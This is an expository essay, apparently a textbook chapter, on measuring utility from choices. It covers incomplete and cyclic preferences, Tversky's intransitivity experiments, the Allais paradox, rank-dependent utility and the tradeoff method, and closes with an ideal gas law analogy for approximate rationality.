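An Aumann utility is one way of filling the gaps in someone's preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in thinking that rational preferences may have gaps, as long as one could fill them without violating any requirement of rationality. The traveller meets this standard, and she could fill her gaps in infinitely many ways. Picking u(Bangkok) = 0.5 because it is in the middle would give her a definite utility, but that number would come from the observer, not from her preferences.

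### Telling indecision from indifference

If the traveller has to choose between Bangkok and a 50% chance of Cardiff, she will take one. Someone who thinks preferences are just choices would conclude that her preferences are complete, but anyone who thinks they are judgements needs a way to tell whether she had a preference, was indifferent or was undecided.

One way to tell indifference from indecision is the small-improvement test, which works best if she is allowed to say that she prefers neither option. Suppose she says this about the trip to Bangkok and the 50% gamble. We then add $50 of spending money to the trip, and she certainly prefers the improved trip to the original. Transitivity requires her to prefer the improved trip to the gamble if she was indifferent before, but not if she was undecided. For example, if the money adds 0.02 to the utility of Bangkok on every function in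 her set, the range becomes 0.42 to 0.62, which still includes 0.5, so she remains undecided.

Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok developed this idea into a theory of choice in 2006. In their theory, someone who is indifferent between two options must compare both with any third option in the same way, but someone who is undecided between them need not. Choices involving a third option can therefore show whether a person is indifferent or undecided.

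The test assumes that indifference is transitive, which is open to dispute. A person may notice a $50 difference when comparing two trips to Bangkok but not when comparing either trip with a gamble on Cardiff, so she could be indifferent between the gamble and each trip. The traveller may also have a preference she has not yet worked out, or it may be vague which option she prefers. The test shows that she does not treat Bangkok and the gamble as exact equals, but not why.

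Forcing her to choose can make her choices go in a circle, even though her preferences do not. If she picks at random whenever she is undecided, she may take the plain trip over the gamble, and later the gamble over the improved trip. She also takes the improved trip over the plain one, which completes the circle.

### Why no utility function fits a cycle

Suppose instead that the traveller really does prefer Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. The proof that no utility function u fits these preferences takes three lines:

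1. Her first two preferences require u(Bangkok) > u(Amsterdam) and u(Cardiff) > u(Bangkok).
2. It follows that u(Cardiff) > u(Amsterdam).
3. But she prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff, which requires u(Amsterdam) > u(Cardiff), a contradiction.

The proof does not use probabilities, so it applies to any decision rule that ranks options by numbers assigned to them. The rule for incomplete preferences cannot represent circular preferences either. If Bangkok beats Amsterdam on every function in a set, and Cardiff beats Bangkok on every one, then Cardiff also beats Amsterdam on every one, so Amsterdam cannot beat Cardiff.

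A different way of combining several utility functions can produce a cycle, however. Perhaps the traveller cares about cost, weather and food, and goes with whichever city is better on two of the three:

| Consideration | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cardiff | Bangkok | Amsterdam |
| Weather | Bangkok | Amsterdam | Cardiff |
| Food | Amsterdam | Cardiff | Bangkok |

Each consideration ranks the cities consistently, but most considerations favor Bangkok over Amsterdam, Cardiff over Bangkok, and Amsterdam over Cardiff. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) includes a related theorem for preferences that satisfy independence but may be neither complete nor transitive. The theorem uses several groups of utility functions, and the person likes one option at least as well as another if every function in at least one group ranks it at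 least as high. In such a theory, each city has a utility under each consideration but no single overall utility for the person.

Another way to deal with cycles is to describe the options in more detail. The philosopher John Broome argues that if the alternatives affect how someone sees an option, the option's description should include that effect. Cardiff when she could have had Amsterdam would then be a different option from Cardiff when she could have had Bangkok, and there would be no cycle. But if we always redescribe options like this, each one appears in only one comparison. Any set of choices between pairs would then fit some ranking, and we could infer nothing about Cardiff and Amsterdam from her choice between Cardiff and Bangkok. So redescription helps us measure utility only if we have grounds for limiting it.

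### Fishburn's numbers for pairs

Most theorists consider cyclic preferences irrational, but Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) list Peter Fishburn among the exceptions. Fishburn developed a theory in which numbers belong to pairs of options instead of single options. Write φ(A, B) for the strength of the person's preference for A over B. The theory has three parts:

- The person prefers A to B if φ(A, B) is positive, and is indifferent if it is 0.
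- φ is *skew-symmetric*, which means that φ(B, A) = −φ(A, B).
- To compare a lottery with another option, we average φ over the lottery's prizes, using their probabilities as weights. If both options are lotteries, we average over every pair of prizes.

Expected utility theory is the special case in which φ(A, B) = u(A) − u(B). The general theory also allows cycles. For example, let φ(Bangkok, Amsterdam) = 2, φ(Cardiff, Bangkok) = 1 and φ(Amsterdam, Cardiff) = 1. No utility function u gives these values, because differences in utility around a cycle add up to 0, and these add up to 4.

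We can still measure these numbers by offering gambles. Suppose the traveller chooses between Amsterdam for certain and a lottery that yields Bangkok with probability p and Cardiff otherwise. The lottery's advantage over Amsterdam is 2p − (1 − p), which is 0 at p = 1/3. Her indifference at 1/3 shows that she prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam twice as strongly as she prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff. Offering her Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff gives the third number relative to the other two.

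Under Fishburn's theory, these two answers also imply that she will be indifferent between Cardiff and a coin toss between Amsterdam and Bangkok. If she is not, the theory is wrong about her, so it can be tested against her choices. If her preferences satisfy the theory's axioms, φ is unique except for its unit. Its zero is fixed because it represents indifference.

The theory can recommend a choice even when every city is worse than some other city. A lottery with a 25% chance of Amsterdam, 25% of Bangkok and 50% of Cardiff has an advantage over Amsterdam of 0.25 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, and its advantages over Bangkok and Cardiff are also 0. She therefore does not prefer any available option to this lottery.

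φ does not measure how much she wants any one city. Adding the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok to the step from Bangkok to Cardiff gives 3, but comparing Cardiff with Amsterdam directly gives −1, so we cannot find the value of Cardiff by adding steps. As with expected utility, the measurement also depends on assuming a decision rule, here that she averages φ, weighted by the probabilities.

### Tversky's experiment

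Whether anyone needs such a theory depends on whether real preferences go in circles. The best-known evidence comes from Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, who designed an experiment to produce cycles. The participants chose between pairs of these gambles, each of which paid nothing if they lost:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
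| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed a gamble's prize in figures and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc. This made small differences in probability harder to judge than differences in prizes. Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences when comparing neighbouring gambles, such as a and b, and choose the larger prize. Between a and e, the difference in probability would be too large to ignore, so they would choose e.

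Eighteen Harvard students took part in a preliminary session, and Tversky invited back the eight whose choices showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair 20 times. One student chose a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, but chose a over e in only 15%.

Tversky counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight students had cycles, and the violations were statistically significant for five in Tversky's test. One student explained that he went by the prize when the gambles were close and by the probability when they were far apart. The students were still almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

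The cycles depended on how close together the gambles' probabilities were. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the differences in probability. Tversky claimed only that suitable conditions can reliably produce intransitive choices, not that people's preferences are intransitive in general.

### Cycles or changing preferences

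Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object to inferring that a person prefers whichever of two options she chooses more often. They describe an adviser who lets a student propose two meeting places at a time and always picks the one closer to where she is teaching that day. She teaches in three buildings. From nearest to farthest, the places are ordered ABC from one building, BCA from another and CAB from the third. Over many meetings, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her choices form a cycle by Tversky's standard, although her preferences on any one day are transitive.

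Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether someone's choices could come from a changing mixture of transitive rankings. Let P(A, B) be the proportion of trials on which the person chooses A over B. If every ranking in the mixture is transitive, then for any three options:

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

Anyone who ranks A above B and B above C must rank A above C. If someone ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time, she must do both at least 80% of the time, so she must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. If she did so only 70% of the time, she would fail this test, even though the options she usually chose from each pair would form a transitive ranking. The adviser passes because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is the maximum allowed.

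The student in Tversky's experiment who chose a over e in only 15% of trials fails it. This student chose a over c in 70% of trials and c over e in 60%, and 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is more than 1. But with only 20 trials per pair, a failure of this size could be due to chance. Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of the eight students had proportions outside the limits, though the departure was statistically significant for only one.

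They also repeated the experiment with 18 students who were not selected for being prone to cycles. The students chose between updated versions of Tversky's gambles, gambles with equal expected values, and gambles for prizes such as films and sandwiches. Only two of the 54 resulting sets of choices, both from the same student, violated the limits significantly, which is no more than one would expect by chance. The test was sensitive enough to find most violations, as it detected about 77% of them in simulated data from outside the limits.

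Passing this test does not prove that someone has transitive preferences. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that some random procedures for choosing among three options also produce few cycles. Tversky and most later experimenters did not let people say that they were indifferent or undecided, so a cycle in people's choices may come from indifference or indecision. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend experiments that allow people to express indifference.

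Some people do seem to have real cycles, however. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from Tversky's study and four replications. Of the 116 participants, 26 had dropped out at screening, leaving 90 with full data. For 27 of these, a Bayesian analysis strongly supported models that violate the limits for transitive mixtures. A more conventional analysis put the number at 18. In Regenwetter and colleagues' sample, the Bayesian analysis found only one such person.

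Cycles in the majority of a person's choices were also partly predictable. For 60 of the 90 people with full data, Ranyard and colleagues made a prediction from the person's other choices. Models with such cycles fitted best for 19 of the 29 people predicted to have them, but for only 4 of the other 31. Random variation would not explain this difference.

The model that did best for most of these people weighs one gamble's advantage in probability against the other's advantage in prize money. Like Fishburn's theory, it compares two options directly instead of first giving each its own value. But the gambles in these experiments came from a set that Tversky designed to produce cycles, so the proportion of people who choose in cycles is probably lower in ordinary decisions. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) found that, on average, only 7.7% of violations of consistent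 choice depended on transitivity. Most were direct reversals, in which someone chooses A over B and also B over A.

### How far a cycle spreads

Even a real cycle may affect only some of a person's preferences. Suppose the traveller's preferences among the three cities go in a circle, but she prefers each city to staying at home, and a month in Japan to any of the cities. We can set home at 0 and Japan at 1, and ask what chance of Japan, otherwise staying at home, she likes as much as each city. If she answers 50% for Amsterdam, 55% for Bangkok and 60% for Cardiff, these numbers conflict with her preference for Amsterdam over Cardiff. But she may still consistently prefer every city to a 40% chance of Japan, and a 70% chance of Japan to any of them.

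We would then know that home is worst, Japan is best and the cities lie about halfway between, but not how to rank the cities among themselves. This resembles the range of 0.4 to 0.6 for someone who is undecided about Bangkok. But every utility function in the undecided traveller's set fits all her preferences, so any of them could be a reasonable way for her to make up her mind. For the traveller with the cycle, no function that gives each city a utility between 0.5 and 0.6 fits all her preferences, so we would have to disregard one of them to give her a utility function. If cycles ran through all her options, not even a partial ranking would be left, only her preferences between pairs and, if she satisfied Fishburn's axioms, their relative strengths.

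## When people depart from expected utility under risk

Someone can rank every gamble, without gaps or cycles, and still break the independence axiom. No utility function then fits her choices if we assume she maximises expected utility, but one may fit if we assume she follows a different decision rule. Whether it is the only one depends on how the new rule allows her to use probabilities.

### The Allais choices

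In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which many people break independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with 100 numbered tickets. Someone draws one ticket at random, and the gambles pay as follows:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
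| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁ but L₃ to L₄. They don't want to risk ending up with nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain. Both L₃ and L₄ will probably pay nothing, so the larger prize seems worth a slightly smaller chance of winning.

However, the two gambles in each pair pay the same as each other on tickets 35–100. On the other tickets, L₁ pays the same as L₃, and L₂ pays the same as L₄. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers L₂ to L₁ to prefer L₄ to L₃ as well. We can also show directly that no utility function u fits the common pattern. The zero point of utility is arbitrary, so let u($0) = 0.

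1. If she prefers L₂ to L₁, then u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500) + 0.66u($2,400), which simplifies to 0.34u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500).
2. If she prefers L₃ to L₄, then 0.33u($2,500) > 0.34u($2,400), which contradicts the first result.

The proof holds for any shape of u, however little the person cares about an extra $100. Larger sums produce the same conflict. *A Genuine Rank-Dependent Generalization of the von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theorem* (Abdellaoui, 2002) uses a version in which most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

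One way to keep expected utility theory is to redescribe the outcomes, as Broome does with cycles. Winning nothing may be worse after turning down a certain $2,400, because of the regret. Suppose winning nothing with this regret has utility −d, and let u($2,400) = 1. Both preferences then fit the theory if u($2,500) is above 34/33, or about 1.03, and d is greater than 33u($2,500) − 34.

This removes the contradiction, but her choices still fit a wide range of utilities. The utility of $2,500 could be 1.04 if d is 0.5, or 2 if d is 33. To choose between them, we would need another way to find out how much she minds the regret.

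### Weighting the chances

The alternative is to leave the outcomes alone and change the decision rule. The simplest change is to replace each probability with a weight, but this can violate *stochastic dominance*, the principle that an option with better chances of good outcomes, and no worse chance of any, is preferable. Suppose someone's utility is linear in money, and she gives any even chance a weight of 0.4. An even chance of $100 or $101 is then worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 101 = 80.4 to her, so she would rather have $90 for certain, although the gamble pays at least $100.

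John Quiggin avoided this in the early 1980s by weighting the chance of getting *at least* a certain outcome. Let x₁ be the worst outcome of a gamble, x₂ the next worst, and so on, and let p₂ be the chance of getting x₂ or better. The value of the gamble is:

u(x₁) + w(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + w(p₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

To value a gamble, the person starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by a weight that depends on how likely she is to do at least that well. The weighting function w increases from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. If a gamble yields X with probability p and a worse outcome x otherwise, its value is w(p)u(X) + [1 − w(p)]u(x). This model is called *rank-dependent utility* because an outcome's weight depends on where it ranks among the gamble's outcomes.

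Four well-known theories use this formula in different ways:

| Theory | What the weights apply to | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Probabilities | w(p) = p, so the weights are the probabilities |
| Rank-dependent utility | The chance of getting at least a given outcome | w may be curved |
| Cumulative prospect theory | The same for gains; for losses, the chance of doing at least that badly | Utility depends on gains and losses from a reference point, with a separate weighting function for losses |
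| Buchak's risk-weighted theory | The person's own credence that she will get at least a given outcome | w represents her attitude to risk, which may be rational |

Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, usually also includes *loss aversion*, meaning that a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. For gambles with only gains, the theory has the same formula as rank-dependent utility.

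Lara Buchak's theory differs mainly in what the weights mean. Someone who gives an even chance a weight of 0.25 may know that the chance is 50% but be unwilling to accept a risk of something bad for a chance of something good. Buchak derives her rule from essentially Savage's axioms, with a weaker condition in place of the sure-thing principle.

All of these theories except expected utility allow the Allais pattern. Suppose a person's utility is linear in money and she weights every probability correctly except 99%, which she treats as 98%. To her, L₁ is worth 0.98 × 2,400 + 0.33 × 100 = 2,385, so she prefers the certain $2,400. L₃ is worth 0.33 × 2,500 = 825 and L₄ only 0.34 × 2,400 = 816, so she prefers L₃. In general, the pattern requires 1 − w(0.99) to exceed w(0.34) − w(0.33), which means the last percentage point before certainty must count for more than the one between 33% and 34%.

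The weights also let us describe the difference between the two travellers who are both indifferent between Bangkok and a 75% chance of Cardiff. If we set the utility of Amsterdam to 0 and that of Cardiff to 1, the formula implies only that u(Bangkok) = w(0.75). Both sides of this equation could equal 0.75 for the traveller who likes Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff, and 0.5 for the one who hates suspense. It is hard to tell from their choices which traveller has which values.

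### One choice, two utility curves

Suppose someone is indifferent between $25 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. One explanation is that she weights each outcome by its probability, and her utility is the square root of the dollar amount. The gamble's expected utility is then 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as the utility of $25. Another is that her utility is linear in money, but she gives the 0.5 chance of $100 a weight of 0.25, so the gamble is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25.

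The two explanations imply different things about what she wants. If her utility is the square root of the dollar amount, going from nothing to $25 matters as much to her as going from $25 to $100. If it is linear, the second step matters three times as much.

Many other curves fit as well. All that her indifference establishes is that u($25)/u($100) = w(0.5), if we let u($0) = 0. We could ask her about other gambles between a prize and nothing, but no number of such questions would be enough. The square-root explanation with w(p) = p and the linear one with w(p) = p² give the same answer to every one of them:

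| Gamble | Certain amount she likes as much: square-root utility, w(p) = p | Certain amount she likes as much: linear utility, w(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100, otherwise $0 | $25 | $25 |
| 80% chance of $100, otherwise $0 | $64 | $64 |
| 50% chance of $100, otherwise $25 | $56.25 | $43.75 |

The last gamble separates the explanations because it has no outcome with a utility of zero. On the square-root explanation, its utility is (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5, so it is worth a sure 7.5² = 56.25. On the linear explanation, it is worth 25 + 0.25 × 75 = 43.75. So the problem is partly that we asked the wrong questions. But if we allowed any utility curve and any weighting function, many pairs would still fit the answer to this question alone. We need a series of questions designed so that the weights don't matter.

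### Letting the weight cancel

*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) provides such a series, called the tradeoff method. It finds amounts of money that are equally far apart in utility, even when we don't know the weights.

Choose an event, such as a coin landing heads, and two small reference amounts, say $0 and $4. Then ask for the amount x₁ that would make the person indifferent between these gambles:

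- x₁ if the coin lands heads, and $0 if it lands tails
- $25 if the coin lands heads, and $4 if it lands tails

The first gamble is $4 worse on tails, so x₁ has to be enough above $25 to make up for it. Let s be the weight she gives to heads when heads has the better outcome. Her indifference implies:

s·u(x₁) + (1 − s)·u(0) = s·u(25) + (1 − s)·u(4)

We can rearrange this to put the amounts for heads on one side:

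s[u(x₁) − u(25)] = (1 − s)[u(4) − u(0)]

Now ask the question again with x₁ in place of $25, and call the answer x₂. The same steps give:

s[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − s)[u(4) − u(0)]

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal. Dividing both by s gives u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(25). The step from x₁ to x₂ is therefore worth the same to her as the step from $25 to x₁, for any s above 0. We can continue with x₃, x₄ and so on until we cover the range we need.

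This distinguishes the two explanations in the last example. Someone with square-root utility who does not distort the probability will answer $49, $81 and $121, and someone with linear utility who gives heads a weight of 0.25 will answer $37, $49 and $61. The first person's steps grow from $24 to $32 to $40 because each extra dollar is worth less to them. The second person's steps are all $12. They would all be $4 if that person weighted heads at 0.5, so the weight affects the size of the steps but not whether they are equal.

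The cancellation works only if s is the same in every gamble. In a rank-dependent theory, s is certain to be the same only if heads always has the better outcome or always has the worse one. The reference amounts must therefore lie outside the range we are measuring, as $0 and $4 do here. For cumulative prospect theory, the amounts we are measuring must also be all gains or all losses.

The observer also doesn't need to know how likely the event is. Wakker and Deneffe point out that the event could be the success of an operation, or that the observer could even tell people an outcome will "probably" occur, as long as they give that word the same weight each time. The method also works within a single event when the value of a prize depends on the state of the world. It can show that the utility curves for rain and dry weather have different shapes, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity about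 the person betting on the weather.

An easier remedy for probability weighting is to use gambles with a one-in-three chance of the better prize, because studies suggest that people on average give this chance its proper weight. But individuals may differ greatly from the average, and the tradeoff method has the advantage of removing each person's own distortion.

Once we know someone's utilities, we can use them to find her weights. If the tradeoff questions show that her utility is linear, and she is indifferent between $25 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, then w(0.5) = 0.25. Abdellaoui (2000), in *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, measured utilities and weights in these two steps, without assuming a shape for either curve. For gains, the utility functions were concave, meaning that each additional dollar added less utility. So probability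 weighting alone did not explain people's aversion to gambles.

### What replaces independence

The method assumes that people follow the rank-dependent formula. Abdellaoui's 2002 theorem gives the conditions under which preferences fit that formula. It keeps completeness, transitivity and a form of continuity from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but replaces independence with stochastic dominance and *probability trade-off consistency*. We can explain the latter with the Allais choices for $1 million and $5 million.

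Someone who prefers a certain $1 million to the gamble on $5 million gives up a 10% chance of $5 million to raise her chance of at least $1 million from 99% to 100%. In the other choice, she declines to give up a 10% chance of $5 million to raise her chance of at least $1 million from 10% to 11%. Since both increases require giving up the same thing, her choices reveal that the increase from 99% to 100% has more impact than the increase from 10% to 11%.

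Probability trade-off consistency requires that none of her other choices reveal the opposite. If the increase from 99% to 100% has more impact here, it must also have more impact when the prizes are holidays or when we use a different measuring rod. Independence is stricter because it requires equal increases in probability to have equal impact everywhere. Trade-off consistency allows their impact to vary along the probability scale, but it must vary in the same way whatever the prizes are.

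The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if they fit the rank-dependent formula. The utility function is then unique except for its zero and unit, and the weighting function is completely unique. But if there are only two distinct outcomes, the utilities are trivial and the weights are not fixed. Independence implies both of the conditions that replace it, so everyone who satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms also satisfies these conditions.

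Earlier derivations of the formula required a rich set of outcomes, such as all possible sums of money. Abdellaoui's derivation allows any set, because the probabilities can vary continuously even if the outcomes can't. The traveller has no city between Bangkok and Cardiff to use in a tradeoff question, but if her preferences among lotteries over the three cities satisfy the conditions, they still determine her utility for Bangkok.

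### How far the measurements disagree

If people maximised expected utility and made no mistakes, every sound method of measuring their utilities would give the same result. Wakker and Deneffe compared the tradeoff method with two older ones. In the *certainty-equivalent* method, people consider a fixed gamble and state which certain outcome would be equally good. In the *probability-equivalent* method, they consider a fixed certain outcome and state what chance of the best outcome would make a gamble equally good. Both older methods calculate utilities on the assumption that people do not distort probabilities.

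In the first experiment, participants imagined that they had one of two diseases and had to choose an operation before learning which. The experimenters told them only roughly how likely each disease was. With the first disease, they would live for 5 years after the common operation but only 2 after the new one. With the second, they would live for 6 years after the common operation, and they had to say how many years the new one must offer for the two operations to be equally good overall. The experimenters then used each answer in place of the 6 years in the next question.

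Wakker and Deneffe could analyse the answers of 41 of the 54 participants. The table shows the averages, on a scale that assigns a utility of 0 to 6 years and 1 to each person's fourth tradeoff answer, which averaged 31.5 years. Only 20 people answered the probability questions.

| Utility according to the tradeoff method | Years with this utility: tradeoff method | Years with this utility: certainty equivalents | Utility of the tradeoff answer: probability equivalents |
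|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 0.535 |
| 0.5 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 0.698 |
| 0.75 | 23.1 | 21.4 | 0.875 |

The first two methods give results less than two years apart, though the differences are statistically significant. The third method's results are much further away. Surviving about 11 years is a quarter of the way up the utility scale by the tradeoff method, but more than halfway up by the probability method. Fourteen of the 20 people gave probabilities above the tradeoff utility in all three questions, and nobody gave probabilities at or below it in all three.

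A second experiment, with 36 people in the analysis, used imaginary investments whose returns depended on an election. Here the certainty-equivalent and tradeoff methods did not differ significantly. On average, the outcome with a utility of 0.25 was 21.6% of the way up each person's range of money by the certainty-equivalent method and 23.8% by the tradeoff method. Probability equivalents were again too high, at 0.358 instead of 0.25, though the gap was smaller than for years of life.

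The choice of method also affects how utility for years of life compares with utility for money. With the older methods, people appeared significantly more averse to risk with years of life than with money, which under expected utility theory would mean that their utility function for years of life was more sharply curved. With the tradeoff method, the two utility functions were about equally curved. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that the older methods showed a difference because people depart further from expected utility when the outcomes are years of life, not because additional years lose their value faster than additional money does.

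These results call for caution, partly because the stakes were imaginary. The tradeoff questions always came first and the probability questions last, because later questions used earlier answers, so fatigue or practice could explain some of the differences. An error in one tradeoff answer also carries over into the next. The experiments show that the methods disagree, but which one is right depends on the theory, so the tradeoff method's agreement with rank-dependent theory does not make it correct.

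Probability weighting cannot explain all of the disagreement, either. Suppose someone names $25 as the certain amount she likes as much as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If we later ask what chance of $100 she likes as much as a certain $25, she should say 50%, however she weights probabilities, because the comparison is the same. *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985) describes a consistency test based on this idea, which any theory that multiplies utilities by fixed weights should pass. Wakker and Deneffe cite that paper for the finding that existing methods give systematically different results.

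Prospect theory's reference point offers one explanation. When the certain amount is fixed at $25, a person may start to think of it as hers, so that the gamble becomes a chance to gain $75 or lose $25. Suppose her utility is linear, she does not distort probabilities, and losses count double. She is then indifferent when 75p = 2 × 25 × (1 − p), which gives p = 0.4. We would infer a utility of 0.4 for $25, although it should be 0.25. Wakker and Deneffe suggest instead that people pay more attention to probabilities when they have to answer with one.

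Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, tested whether prospect theory could account for the gap between certainty-equivalent and probability-equivalent utilities. When they corrected both using prospect theory's estimates of probability weighting and loss aversion, the discrepancies in their experiment disappeared. This is good evidence that the theory captures much of the error in the older methods, but weaker evidence that the corrected utilities are right, because two methods can give the same wrong answer. Even if a standard correction works on average, it will be too large for some people and too small for others.

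### Whether the problem has only moved

A critic could say that none of this determines utility from choices, because it only replaces the assumption that people maximise expected utility with the assumption that they follow the rank-dependent formula. If we drop that assumption too, choices again leave utility undetermined.

The critic is right about this, as the earlier example proves. Suppose someone likes $25 as much as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and $56.25 as much as an even chance of $100 or $25. These answers fit a square-root utility with undistorted probabilities. They also fit a linear utility if the weight she gives to an even chance of $100 is 0.25 when the other prize is nothing and about 0.42 when the other prize is $25.

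The same method works for every gamble between two amounts of money. The certain amount she likes as much as the gamble lies some fraction of the way from the worse prize to the better one, and linear utility always fits if that fraction is the weight on the better prize. Even her tradeoff answers of $49, $81 and $121 fit linear utility, because a weight that can change with the prizes no longer cancels.

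Weights might also depend on what is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory by Bottomley and Williamson (2024) in which a person's attitude to risk may vary with the utilities involved. If that theory were true of someone, her tradeoff answers would not generally be equally spaced in utility.

Defenders of the rank-dependent approach can reply that their assumption is testable. Suppose a person's tradeoff answers are $37, $49 and $61, with reference amounts of $0 and $4. We can replace the $0 with $1 and ask what amount should replace the $4 to keep her indifferent in the first question. If she says $5, the assumption implies that the new reference amounts will also reproduce the steps from $37 to $49 and from $49 to $61. If they don't, and she hasn't made a mistake, no utility function and weighting function together fit her answers. A rule that let the weights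 depend on the prizes in any way could fit every outcome of this test.

Abdellaoui reports a more direct test that he and Bertrand Munier ran on 36 people. For each person, the researchers first found two increases in probability that had the same impact on choices. They then changed what they measured the increases against and checked whether the impacts were still equal, as probability trade-off consistency requires. On average they were, with no significant difference (p = 0.6). The same data clearly contradicted expected utility, since an increase from zero had more impact than an equally large increase from a higher probability.

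This supports the rank-dependent formula over expected utility, but not very strongly. A test with 36 people could miss a real difference. Comparing averages can also hide departures from the formula that go in opposite directions for different people. And the increases were always in the chance of getting at least the same prize, so the test did not check whether the order of impact stays the same when the prize changes.

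Even a perfect result would not rule out the critic's linear explanation, because that explanation implies exactly the same choices between those gambles as the square-root one. A test can establish only that *some* utility function and weighting function of the rank-dependent kind fit the person's choices. To conclude that the utility function is hers, we must also assume that the weight she gives to a chance depends on the prizes only through how she ranks them, not on how much more she wants one than another.

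This assumption is much weaker than expected utility, which fixes every weight in advance. Someone can satisfy it while making the Allais choices and giving an even chance a weight of 0.25. Her utilities are then as determinate as those of someone who obeys all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The critic's explanation needs a separate weight for each pair of prizes, chosen so that together they look like a curved utility function. That complexity is a reason to prefer the simpler explanation, but the reason doesn't come from her choices.

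## What the ideal gas law shows about approximate rationality

The ideal gas law is PV = nRT, where P is a gas's pressure, V its volume, n the amount of gas in moles, T its absolute temperature and R a constant. No real gas obeys the law exactly, because the law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. Chemists use it anyway, since it is simple and usually close to the truth.

One could defend expected utility theory in the same way. Perhaps nobody maximises expected utility exactly, but most people come close enough for us to measure their utilities by assuming they do. If so, we could skip more complicated decision rules, such as rank-dependent ones, and read the traveller's indifference at 75% as a utility of about 0.75 for Bangkok.

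### Where the gas law fails

Johannes van der Waals's equation of 1873 corrects the law for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. For one mole of gas, it is:

P = RT/(V − b) − a/V²

The constant b represents the space the molecules themselves take up, which raises the pressure, and a represents their attraction, which lowers it. For carbon dioxide, b is about 0.0427 and a is about 3.64, if we measure volume in litres and pressure in bars. At 300 K (27 °C), the two equations give these pressures for one mole:

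| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.4 litres | 1.114 bar | 1.108 bar | About 0.5% |
| 1 litre | 24.9 bar | 22.4 bar | About 10% |
| 0.1 litres | 249 bar | 71 bar | A factor of 3.5 |

Van der Waals's equation is also an approximation, but the comparison shows how quickly the simpler law loses accuracy. At 0.1 litres, real carbon dioxide at this temperature is partly liquid. Tom Slee, in a comment on Brian Weatherson's *Idealisations in Economics* (2004), points out that physicists often start with the ideal gas law and add corrections, but this does not work for liquids because the forces between the molecules are too important to treat as corrections.

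The direction of the error can change too. At all three volumes in the table, the attraction between molecules matters more than their size, so the ideal gas law gives too high a pressure. Below about 0.06 litres, size matters more, and the law gives too low a pressure. At 0.05 litres, van der Waals's equation gives almost four times the ideal pressure. Someone who knew only that carbon dioxide approximately obeys the law would not know whether to correct a result upwards or downwards. To rely on an idealisation, we need to know where its errors are small, and it helps to know their direction.

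We can ask the same about expected utility theory. If the traveller likes some city as much as a chance p of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, the theory gives the city a utility of p, but its utility is really w(p) if she weights probabilities. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates probability weighting with the following weights:

| Chance of Cardiff she likes as much as the city | Utility according to expected utility theory | Utility if she has these weights |
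|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The theory's figure is five times too low in the first row and about 4% too high in the last. The error changes direction somewhere in between, and the studies that found a roughly correct average weight for a one-in-three chance suggest that this happens near that probability. So we know a little about where the theory is accurate for people on average. But weights may differ greatly from person to person, whereas a and b are the same for every sample of carbon dioxide.

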